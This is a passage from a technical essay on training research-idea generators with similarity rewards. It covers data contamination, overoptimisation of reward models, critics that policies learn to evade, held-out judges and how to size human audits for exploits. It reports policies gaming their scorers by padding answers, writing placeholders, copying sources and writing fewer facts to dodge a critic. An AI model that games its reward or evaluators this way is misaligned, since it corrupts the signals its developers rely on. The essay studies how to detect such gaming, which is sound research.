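Contamination can dominate training even if it affects a minority of papers. Suppose the starting model was trained on 30% of the papers and matches those 40% of the time, but matches the others only 2% of the time. The familiar papers then account for about 90% of all matches. With a perfect scorer and groups of eight, nearly every group on a familiar paper contains both matches and non-matches, compared with 15% of the other groups. The policy learns only from these mixed groups, and about three quarters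 of them come from familiar papers. It may mostly learn to retrieve papers, which doesn't help with unanswered questions.

Developers usually guard against contamination by keeping only papers that appeared after the starting model's knowledge cutoff, as Salimi and colleagues did. They should use the date of the first public version, since many papers circulate as preprints months before their conference. When a developer switches to a newer starting model with a later cutoff, part of the old pool becomes contaminated, which is perhaps the best reason to replace reference ideas.

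A date that separates training papers from test papers, like the one in *GIANTS*, keeps the test references out of reinforcement learning, but the starting model could still have been trained on them. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) considered both this date and their models' knowledge cutoffs. They trained on conference papers from 2024 and tested on papers from 2025, and they write that the cutoffs limited them to this one-year split.

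*HindSight* compares ideas with papers from the 30 months after June 2023, using a Llama model whose knowledge extends to December 2023. The model could therefore have been trained on papers from the first six months of that period, which would make up a fifth of the pool if papers appeared at a steady rate. *HindSight* describes these six months as a safety margin, but a real margin would require a knowledge cutoff before the June 2023 split date.

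Limiting what a system can look up doesn't rule out leakage either. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) let agents retrieve only papers available at the time of ideation, but notes that the underlying models may have been trained on later ones. The agents' ideas covered 28.5% of the next year's frontier keywords, compared with 36.5% for human papers that built on the same literature. Leakage should have raised the agents' figure, so it can't explain why they did worse. During reinforcement learning, the same leakage would inflate the reward.

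### Separate papers for the scorer and the policy

A trained scorer can also be contaminated. Kale and colleagues split 100,000 computer science papers into two equal sets, one for training their reward model and the other for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the policy and the reward model had learned from the same papers, the policy might have reproduced an idea from its fine-tuning data, and the reward model might have returned the citation class it had memorized for that idea. The score would then be weak evidence of how the reward model rates new ideas.

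Kale and colleagues say they divided the papers to avoid memorization and overlap between the distributions of the two sets. The division deals with memorization of individual papers, but it can't do much about overlap, because both sets come from the same collection and have the same mix of publication years and citation classes. A phrase that goes with high citation counts in one set will also do so in the other. The papers date from 2010 to 2024 and aren't split by date, and both the reward model and the policy start from Qwen3-8B, which may have been trained on many of them. No run in the main experiments uses the same papers in both sets, so the benefit of the division is unknown.

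Kale and colleagues' reward model predicts citations and doesn't use a reference idea, but the precaution also applies to a similarity scorer such as PrefBERT, which is trained on rated pairs. It doesn't apply to a general LLM judge, which has no task-specific training set to keep separate.

### Several references for one question

The nearest-neighbor estimator that earned nothing in the running example would earn full reward if the references also included a paper that used one. Wang and colleagues generalize this. They retrieve the ten later papers whose embeddings lie closest to a generated proposal, have GPT-4.1-mini rate the proposal against each, and keep the highest rating:

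$$\text{FAS}(\hat P) = \max_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{R}_{10}(\hat P)} s(\hat P, p),$$

where $\hat P$ is the proposal and $\mathcal{R}_{10}(\hat P)$ the set of retrieved papers. They used this score only for evaluation. The training was supervised fine-tuning on proposals that a language model had written from published papers, so their results don't show how a policy would exploit the score.

Fine-tuning raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 63.0 to 69.7. Graduate students with reviewing experience compared 60 of the fine-tuned model's proposals with proposals derived from real papers on the same questions, and each side won 25 times. This is encouraging, although the students were rarely unanimous. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 62.6 when given only the research question without the earlier papers, so much of the score seems to come from being on the right topic.

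If the reward were the maximum score over ten papers, the judge would have ten chances to wrongly accept each idea. The single-call judge would wrongly accept about 31% of non-matching ideas if its errors were independent, the same rate as with lists of ten. Its precision would stay at 21% only if the extra references raised the share of matching ideas from 2% to about 12%. Vague answers would also benefit, because they would only have to be compatible with one of the ten papers.

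The retrieval step adds another weakness because the proposal determines which papers it is compared with. A policy could drift toward crowded topics, where a close paper is easy to find, even if its proposals no longer answer the question. Catching this would require a separate relevance check. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score favors mainstream and incremental directions even without such drift.

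Rewarding the share of references covered is riskier than taking the maximum. *I2C-GRPO* (2026) does this in another task, training language-model agents to investigate alerts about denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic. A model checks which entries on a ranked list of $K$ reference insights an agent's findings match, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} M_k\, w_k^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^2},$$

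where $M_k$ is 1 if entry $k$ is matched and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is its weight. With three entries and invented weights of 3, 2 and 1, matching only the most important one earns 0.64, and matching all three earns 1. The paper notes that a policy can raise its expected reward by asserting more candidate findings. Squaring the weights makes the less important entries worth less, but a wrong guess still costs nothing.

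For research ideas, it is better to reward only the maximum similarity to any reference, because the references are alternatives and not parts of one answer. A second match then earns no extra reward. An answer that lists many ideas is still more likely to match at least one reference, so the developer also needs to limit the number of ideas per answer.

### Retraining the scorer on new outputs

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied what happens when developers retrain a reward model repeatedly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns their preferences. Wolf and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, as Gao and colleagues had done. The policy was trained to answer general instructions. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410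 million, and most of the reward models trained on the gold model's preferences had 70 million.

In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled the better answer in each pair, and a new reward model was trained on the labels. The policy then trained against this reward model for 6,000 steps. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from the starting model. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at the same distance if each round restarted the policy from the starting model. Every variant still overoptimized somewhat, and most improved little after the third round.

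The gain appeared even when each reward model was trained on only the 1,000 newest comparisons, the same number as in the first round, so it did not come only from having more labels. But pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. This could be because more data makes any reward model harder to exploit, or because a reward model trained only on recent outputs has no examples of earlier exploits. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the newest one.

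Restarting the policy mattered as much as the data. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final policies worked better, but the worst runs still did not recover. These results suggest that correcting the judge and continuing from the same checkpoint would be a poor choice for the policy that had learned to write placeholders.

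In the simulation, labels are easy to obtain and perfectly consistent. The pooled method had used 4,000 of them by the fourth round, whereas the benchmark of Salimi and colleagues has 177 expert-labeled ideas. A retrained idea scorer would have to learn from far fewer labels, given by experts who sometimes disagree.

### Changing the criteria instead of the judge

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) avoided the need for new human labels. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long, cited answers. A language model scores each answer against a list of criteria. At each training step, a second language model reads several of the policy's answers to the same question and adds criteria for strengths that the list doesn't cover yet. It also adds negative criteria for bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to improve citation scores.

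Removing the evolving criteria lowered average performance by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. This is a modest share of the total benefit, since reinforcement learning with the full method raised the average from 53.9 to 65.6 on top of the gains from fine-tuning. Shao and colleagues attribute the widening gap to the criteria incorporating new knowledge that the policy discovers. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from suppressing exploits.

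Their method also has to catch an exploit before every answer in a group uses it. To keep its list of criteria short, the method deletes any criterion on which all answers in a group score the same and keeps those with the largest differences. If every answer copies its sources, they all score the same on a criterion against copying, so the method deletes it. Keeping it would not help, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which cancels any penalty that all answers share.

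*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, the critic, as an opponent for the policy. The critic reads each answer and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false claim in a biography or a test that a program would fail. An external validator checks whether the error is real. If it is, the critic is rewarded, and otherwise the policy is. This rewards the critic for finding new weaknesses once the policy has fixed the old ones.

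Wu and colleagues compared this critic with a frozen copy. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The policy trained with the frozen critic solved 92.1% of the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark, and the other policy solved 93.3%, a difference of only two problems. The decline in the frozen critic's detection rate is better evidence that the policy had learned to evade it.

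The biographies show how a single score can hide evasion:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |
| Trained critic, random validator | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |

The frozen critic led to the highest share of correct facts, but this was partly because the policy wrote fewer facts. With the trained critic, the policy stated more correct facts than before training and fewer than half as many wrong ones. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the result was slightly worse than no training.

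Each of these systems keeps a part fixed: the gold model in Wolf and colleagues' system, the judge that applies the criteria in Shao and colleagues', and the validator in Wu and colleagues'. Updating the rest of the system doesn't remove a flaw in the fixed part. Wu and colleagues could rely on Wikipedia and on running programs for validation, but research ideas have no comparable validator. If a critic objected that the echo doesn't say what to build, an expert or another language model would still have to decide whether the objection was fair.

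### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested refreshing the references in idea generation. The closest case is the judge that Salimi and colleagues revised, but they changed the scorer, not the references, and did not measure how each revision affected a new training run.

A direct test would start four runs from the same model. The first would keep the papers and the scorer fixed, the second would add new papers at intervals, the third would retrain the scorer on the model's recent outputs, and the fourth would do both. All the papers should postdate the model's knowledge cutoff. Refreshing the pool also enlarges it, so the test needs a fifth run that has all the papers from the start. Retraining also uses more expert labels, so the fixed scorer needs to be trained on the same number of labels, using the starting model's outputs.

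Experts would then rate ideas for questions from unused papers, without knowing which run produced each idea. They would need to rate about 290 ideas per run to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the share of good ideas from 20% to 30% at the 5% significance level. Each run would also need to be repeated with different random seeds, since an exploit may appear in one repetition but not another.

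The scorer should have a known weakness at the start, such as a tendency to accept padded answers. Otherwise, the policy might never find an exploit, and the runs could not show which measure removes one. If new papers reduce only memorization, they should improve results on unused questions without reducing the share of padded answers. Retraining the scorer should reduce that share, at least until the policy finds another exploit.

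## How can better ideas be told from an exploited score?

Whatever defenses a developer uses, someone still has to find out whether a rise in the score came from better ideas. A common first check is a held-out judge, a scorer the developer uses for evaluation but never for training. He-Yueya and colleagues used several held-out judges as well as human raters, and their results are the strongest published case for similarity rewards.

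### A gain that other judges confirm

The policy, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, predicts a paper's main insight from summaries of two papers it builds on. During training, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each prediction's similarity to the reference insight from 1 to 10. He-Yueya and colleagues switched to Gemini 3 Pro for the main evaluation. The training papers are all about language processing and date from before July 2023. The 7,504 test papers are later and cover 16 fields.

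| Model | All test papers | Test papers that share no parent with training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.43 | 4.57 |
| Starting model | 4.75 | 4.87 |
| Fine-tuned on reference insights | 5.01 | 5.10 |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning and insights | 5.05 | 5.11 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.97 | 6.11 |

The overall averages have standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04, so the sampling of test papers cannot explain the difference. The score rose in every field, by 1.47 points in robotics but only 1.00 in language processing, the field of the training papers. Memorized answers or one field's stock phrases would not produce that pattern, though a general exploit such as padding could. Gemini 3 Pro gave its own insights the lowest average in the table, so writing like a Gemini model is not enough to get a high score from it.

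Two PhD students then rated 60 insights for similarity, 30 from each model. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.761 with Gemini 3 Pro's. He-Yueya and colleagues also compared the models pair by pair, excluding ties. The trained policy won 89.7% of pairs by the students' ratings and 71.4% by Gemini 3 Pro's. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit LLM judges, the students' ratings should have shown less improvement than Gemini 3 Pro's. However, the sample is small. The 89.7% figure fits 26 wins in 29 untied pairs, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 73% to 98%.

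He-Yueya and colleagues also compared insights without using a reference insight. SciJudge-30B, a model trained to predict which of two abstracts will attract more citations, chose the trained policy's insights over the starting model's in 68% of comparisons. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and discarded inconsistent results.

### What the GIANTS checks leave open

The students used the same rubric as the judge, so their ratings show that people who apply this definition of similarity see a gain, but not whether the insights are better research. In the paper's only other human ratings, two annotators rated 15 pairs and found the policy's insights conceptually clearer than the starting model's and about as complex to implement.

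The correlation of 0.761 was also measured with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the reward. It pools insights from the trained policy and the starting model. If the judge and the students both rank most of the policy's insights above the starting model's, the correlation will be high even if the judge can't rank two insights from the same model. GRPO depends on ranking insights from the same model, because it compares eight answers from one policy.

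The two Gemini judges also prepared the reference insights. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted them from the papers, and Gemini 3 Pro rewrote them as standalone statements. A preference shared by both models could therefore affect the references, the reward and the main test score. Qwen3-14B, a judge from another developer, also ranked the policy first, but by a smaller margin, and it belongs to the same model family as the policy. Three additional judges gave consistent results.

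An average score also doesn't show how often a policy reproduces the paper's insight. On the rubric, 5 or 6 means that an insight misses at least one core mechanism or misaligns the assumptions, and a strong match starts at 7. An average of 5.97 could come from a policy that nearly always scores 6 and almost never reproduces the paper's insight, or from one that scores 8 half the time and 4 the other half, and so reproduces it often. The share of insights that score 7 or more would distinguish these cases better than the average.

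One published example shows why similarity and clarity are not enough to identify a better idea. The policy had to connect a paper on gates in a model's attention mechanism with a paper on the limits of reinforcement learning. He-Yueya and colleagues consider its answer more grounded than the starting model's, and it does avoid that model's unsupported claim that gates extend reasoning beyond what reinforcement learning achieves. But the policy also wrote "we uncover a hidden interplay" and referred to results, although nobody had run an experiment. It predicted that better attention would help a model succeed in fewer attempts, but did not explain how to build or test such a model.

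### Outside tests of the same model

*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) reports that SciJudge agreed with human annotators about impact 76.7% of the time on a subset of research proposals. The two annotators agreed with each other 80.0% of the time, so experts also find this comparison hard.

If a judge agrees with people on a share $a$ of comparisons and its errors are random, a true preference $t$ shows up as

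$$w = a\,t + (1-a)(1-t).$$

If SciJudge's errors are random, they pull the measured preference toward one half, so with $a = 0.767$ and $w = 0.68$ the true preference for the trained policy would be about 84%. If all the errors favored the policy, the true preference would be only about 45%. The 68% is therefore evidence of better ideas only if SciJudge's errors are mostly unrelated to what the policy learned, such as a clearer style. The agreement rate was also measured on long proposals and may differ for short insights.

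Kargupta and colleagues also tested the trained model, GIANTS-4B, on a different task, proposing research on topics that the US National Science Foundation had funded. Each proposal was compared with a reference plan that GPT-5.1 had reconstructed from the award's documents and later papers. SciJudge preferred GIANTS-4B's proposal in 1.62% of cases, compared with 0.46% and 1.15% for untrained Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. GPT-5.1 judged originality against the closest earlier papers. GIANTS-4B won on originality in 35.57% of cases, compared with 2.53% for both Qwen models and 12.18% for GPT-4.1.

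GIANTS-4B's result for originality is encouraging. Its result for predicted impact is close to zero, but so is that of every untrained model. Neither result isolates the effect of the similarity reward, because Kargupta and colleagues did not include the 4-billion-parameter model from which GIANTS-4B was trained. The task also suits GIANTS-4B poorly, since it learned to write a single insight from two given papers and here its outputs were compared with research plans in several phases.

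### Merit ratings without a reference idea

Salimi and colleagues asked experts to judge the merit of ideas directly. PhD candidates in computer science contributed 30 open questions, none with a reference idea, from their current or planned research. Experts in artificial intelligence then rated anonymized ideas from 1 to 5.

| Criterion | Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Trained policy, best of ten |
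|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 2.83 | 3.11 | 3.43 |
| Feasibility | 3.29 | 2.82 | 3.13 |
| Effectiveness | 2.93 | 2.94 | 3.38 |

This is the most direct evidence from human raters that a similarity reward can improve ideas. The raters had no reference paper, so they could not give an idea points merely for resembling one. Scores for novelty and effectiveness rose. Feasibility fell slightly, although the abstract claims an advantage over the baselines on all three criteria.

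The comparison is uneven, however, because the trained policy wrote ten ideas per question and selected one as the most novel, while the starting model had no selection step. Some of the gain, especially in novelty, could therefore come from selection. Salimi and colleagues used only an LLM judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, to rate the policy without selection. The next table gives the gains over the starting model on that judge's 1-to-5 scale.

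| Source of the questions | Novelty, no selection | Novelty, best of ten | Effectiveness, no selection | Effectiveness, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 papers | +0.37 | +0.51 | +0.30 | +0.39 |
| NeurIPS 2025 papers | +0.64 | +0.69 | +0.49 | +0.60 |
| Papers written by the AI Scientist system | +0.43 | +0.43 | +0.06 | +0.46 |

Without selection, most of the gain remains on questions from conference papers, but nearly all the gain in effectiveness disappears on questions from AI-written papers. The open questions from PhD candidates could resemble either case.

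Salimi and colleagues report the experts' average scores without standard errors. If we assume that the difference between two models varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 1 point, 30 questions would give a margin of error of about 0.37 points. The gains of 0.60 in novelty and 0.45 in effectiveness would exceed that margin, but the loss of 0.16 in feasibility would not. Repeating the comparison with the same experts and one idea per question from each model would remove the main doubt.

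### Experts and LLM judges on DeepInnovator

*DeepInnovator* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a trained policy with its starting model in the same workflow. Each model had up to three rounds of refinement, and the evaluation used its final idea. The reward again involves a reference idea, taken from the real paper. At each round, the scorer sees this idea alongside the policy's previous and new drafts and scores both drafts. The policy earns the difference between the two scores.

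This reward has a weakness of its own. If $s(y^{(k)})$ is the score of draft $k$ and the scorer is consistent, the rewards over $K$ rounds add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[s(y^{(k)})-s(y^{(k-1)})\big] = s(y^{(K)})-s(y^{(0)}).$$

The policy can therefore earn more by starting with a worse draft. Going from 2 to 6 earns 4 points, while going from 5 to 7 earns only 2, even though the final idea is better. The cancellation is approximate because the scorer rates most drafts twice and its ratings may differ. Fan and colleagues report that later drafts increasingly beat the policy's first draft over the early rounds. That could be because refinement improved or because first drafts got worse. Comparing the final ideas with the starting model's avoids this ambiguity.

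Five LLM judges made that comparison in the four fields used for training, and nine experts made it in law, education and biotechnology. The experts' totals below are sums of the published counts for the three fields.

| Criterion | Wins according to LLM judges | Wins according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 80.5% | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Detail | 93.8% | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| Feasibility | 87.6% | 22 of 32 (69%) |
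| Effectiveness | 92.9% | 22 of 37 (59%) |

The experts confirmed the gains in novelty and detail. On effectiveness, meaning whether the idea would solve the problem, the policy won 22 of 37 comparisons. That could easily be chance, since two equally good models would split at least this unevenly about a third of the time. In the LLM judges' ratings, however, effectiveness was one of the policy's clearest improvements.

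The difference in fields may explain part of this disagreement, since the policy had no training in law, education or biotechnology. But one would also expect this pattern if training had made ideas look more complete without making them work better. The percentages leave out pairs in which the expert considered both ideas bad, which for feasibility were 10 of 42 pairs, so a win can still mean the less impractical of two weak ideas.

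### What a held-out judge misses

Mahmoud and colleagues, whose medical and scientific rubrics came up earlier, distinguish two reasons why a score can rise without better answers. In verifier failure, the training judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. In a rubric-design limitation, the judge applies the criteria correctly, but the criteria leave out something important. These correspond, respectively, to the scorer error and the gap between similarity and merit described at the start for idea-similarity rewards.

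Verifier failure and flaws in the rubric require separate tests. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for verifier failure by giving the same answers and rubrics to a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They tested for flaws in the rubric by having the same panel compare answers without it. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it.

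The panel also rated five aspects of the answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Only completeness improved, by 1.07 points. Factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. Mahmoud and colleagues point to the rubrics as a likely cause, because 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something and only 8.6% penalized errors or unwanted content. They did not test this by changing the weights, and they did only one training run per configuration.

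A similarity reward is even more one-sided, because the judge checks for the reference's elements and not for whether the idea would work. A held-out judge with the same instructions as the training judge, such as Gemini 3 Pro in *GIANTS*, can therefore detect only errors in the training judge's scoring. Testing an idea's merit requires a judge that isn't given the reference idea.

Another language model may not reliably tell whether a higher score reflects better ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites findings that the reliability of LLM judges varies widely between tasks, and that LLM reviews of papers focus on technical validity and neglect novelty compared with expert reviews. Such a judge could fail to detect that a policy's ideas are becoming more conventional.

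Held-out judges are still useful for frequent monitoring because they are cheap to run. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a protocol in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another family grade the same answers every 20 steps, on questions unlike those used for training. The protocol tracks the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two judges, the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met, and the training reward. The paper cautions that the stronger judge is not ground truth. A widening gap is a good reason to stop and read samples, but the gap can stay stable during exploitation if both judges reward the same exploit.

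Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, let it write ten answers, and measure how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. A value near zero means that the policy already tends to write such answers unprompted. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ moved closely with the panel's score and peaked within 100 training steps of it. With the weaker training judge, the training reward itself kept rising long after that peak.

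A similar test for research ideas could replace the rubric with the reference idea, using questions outside the training set. If $\Delta$ stopped improving while the reward kept climbing, the policy would probably be exploiting the scorer. Nobody has published such a test. It would measure only how close the policy comes to published ideas, so human readers would still have to judge merit.

### Setting up a human audit

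In a human audit, experts rate the policy's ideas without knowing which model wrote them, and the developer never uses their ratings as reward. The placeholder exploit, which Salimi and colleagues found by reading highly rewarded samples, shows how much even an informal version can reveal. A formal one should keep similarity and merit apart, because the combination of the two indicates what went wrong. Suppose that the training reward has risen:

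| Similarity, rated by experts | Merit, rated by experts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Closer matches and better ideas arrived together |
| Higher | Same or lower | The policy matches papers better, but this does not improve its ideas |
| Same or lower | Same or lower | The policy exploits the scorer |
| Same or lower | Higher | Something else improved the ideas, or the experts like the new style |

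He-Yueya and colleagues had people rate similarity, and Salimi and colleagues had people rate merit. Neither study collected both ratings for the same ideas, so neither can be placed in this table with confidence.

Different experts should give the two ratings. Those who rate merit should see only the question and the idea, because if they also saw the reference, they might fill in what a vague idea leaves out, as the judge did with the placeholder. They could also write down the method an idea specifies before rating it, as suggested earlier for judges.

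The set of ideas that experts rate should mix ideas from the starting model, ideas from the policy at several points in training, and some reference ideas in the same format. If experts don't rate the reference ideas above the starting model's, either the ratings are too noisy to be useful or matching the reference papers is a poor goal.

A developer could plant a few exploits to measure how well the raters spot them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Wangs cited earlier, use a similar approach with judges in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They give a judge known biases so that they can observe when a policy begins to exploit them. A developer could rehearse an audit in the same way, by training a small policy against a judge that favors padding and checking whether the raters notice in time.

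Mahmoud and colleagues' classification of judge errors would make a good checklist for labeling what the raters find. Of 53,447 unjustified credits, 36.0% went to answers that met only part of a criterion, 34.6% to content the answer never stated, and 29.4% to loose matches such as the right general topic. For research ideas, these three categories would cover partial matches, vague or empty answers, and the echo.

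Audits have to be repeated during training. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy, trained with the weaker judge, was tested on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its score rose until step 200, but by step 450 it had lost a quarter of that gain. A single audit at the end would have shown that the policy was better than the starting model, but not that training had gone too far.

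The ratings need to stay out of the reward because the policy could otherwise learn what the raters overlook. Even choosing the checkpoint with the highest rating selects on the ratings, so its rating will tend to be too high. Rating a fresh sample of that checkpoint's ideas after the choice corrects for this.

### How many ideas to read

Suppose that a developer wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the policy's ideas are exploits. By the calculation used earlier for the debate judge's false-positive rate, 59 random ideas without a single exploit are enough, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 5%. Each exploit found raises the number:

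| Exploits found | Ideas needed to keep the 5% bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

The developer should fix the sample size beforehand, since reading more ideas until the result looks good would invalidate the bound. With the smallest sample, 59 ideas and no exploits allowed, a policy whose true exploit rate is just 2% would pass only 30% of the time. With 153 ideas and up to three exploits allowed, it would pass about 63% of the time.

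The calculation assumes that raters recognize every exploit. If they catch only 80% of the planted examples, a true rate of 5% looks like 4%, and they must find no exploits in 74 ideas. The calculation also assumes that the ideas are independent, so each should answer a different question. If a run has five audits, a developer who wants 95% confidence in all of them together can require 99% in each, which takes 90 ideas without an exploit per audit.

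A random sample of ideas can easily miss exploits that are still rare, even though training reinforces them. Suppose the scorer accepts 5% of ideas and 5% of the accepted ones are exploits. Exploits then make up 0.25% of all ideas, and a random sample of 59 has an 86% chance of containing none. A second sample, drawn only from the ideas with the highest rewards, would find them much sooner. With a yes/no scorer, this sample would consist of accepted ideas, and finding no exploits among 59 of them would put an upper bound on the share of accepted ideas that are exploits.

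The developer should not pool the two samples. The random sample estimates what a user of the policy would receive, while the high-reward sample shows what the policy is learning.

Experts must read more ideas to measure a gain in merit than to rule out exploits. If they truly prefer the trained policy's idea in 60% of pairs, a study needs about 190 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the 5% significance level. If they truly prefer it in 70% of pairs, the study needs about 50. Studies with 15 or 30 pairs can therefore confirm only large improvements.

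The reading time is manageable. Five audits, each with 90 random and 90 high-reward ideas, cover 900 ideas. At ten minutes per idea, reading each one once takes 150 hours, and adding a second rater brings the total to 300 hours.

### Expert opinion before an experiment

Even a careful audit collects opinions about ideas that nobody has tried. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how such opinions change once the ideas are carried out. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from human experts and some from a language model, and reviewers scored the finished projects. The next table gives the average changes from the scores the same ideas had received beforehand, as listed in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

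| Criterion | Change for LLM ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

After execution, scores for the LLM ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four criteria. Reviewers had expected the LLM ideas to be more effective, giving them an average of 6.00 versus 4.83 for the human ideas. After execution, the LLM ideas scored lower, at 4.13 versus 4.78, although this difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers have to speculate about whether an idea will work until the project is finished and they can look at the results.

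Selection may have contributed to the drop. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, the LLM agent generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic and ranked them in a tournament. An idea that wins such a tournament is likely to look better than it is, because choosing the best of many ideas favors those the ranking overrates. Reinforcement learning applies much stronger selection, so the scores of its ideas could drop even more when someone tries them.

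Judging a similarity reward requires comparing LLM ideas from before and after training. If the ratings of both sets fell by the same amount when the ideas were carried out, an audit of the written ideas would still identify the better policy. The audit would be misleading if training had mainly improved how ideas look on paper. This is a realistic concern because experts' ratings of DeepInnovator showed clear gains in novelty and detail but an uncertain gain in effectiveness. No published study has carried out ideas from a policy trained on similarity.

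A small test of this kind would be feasible in machine learning, where many ideas need only code and a few days of computation. In the running example, the exact answer is known for simple data, because two normally distributed quantities with correlation $\rho$ have mutual information $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$, or about 0.83 when $\rho = 0.9$. A researcher could build the honest match and check its estimates against this value before trying harder cases.

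The researcher who carries out a bad idea can also improve it. Someone asked to implement the echo would probably recognize the vocabulary, work out how flows might help, and build something sensible. The result would then reflect the researcher's own idea, much as the judge's score earlier reflected an idea the judge had supplied. To prevent this, researchers should record every decision the written idea left open, and reviewers should see that record along with the results.
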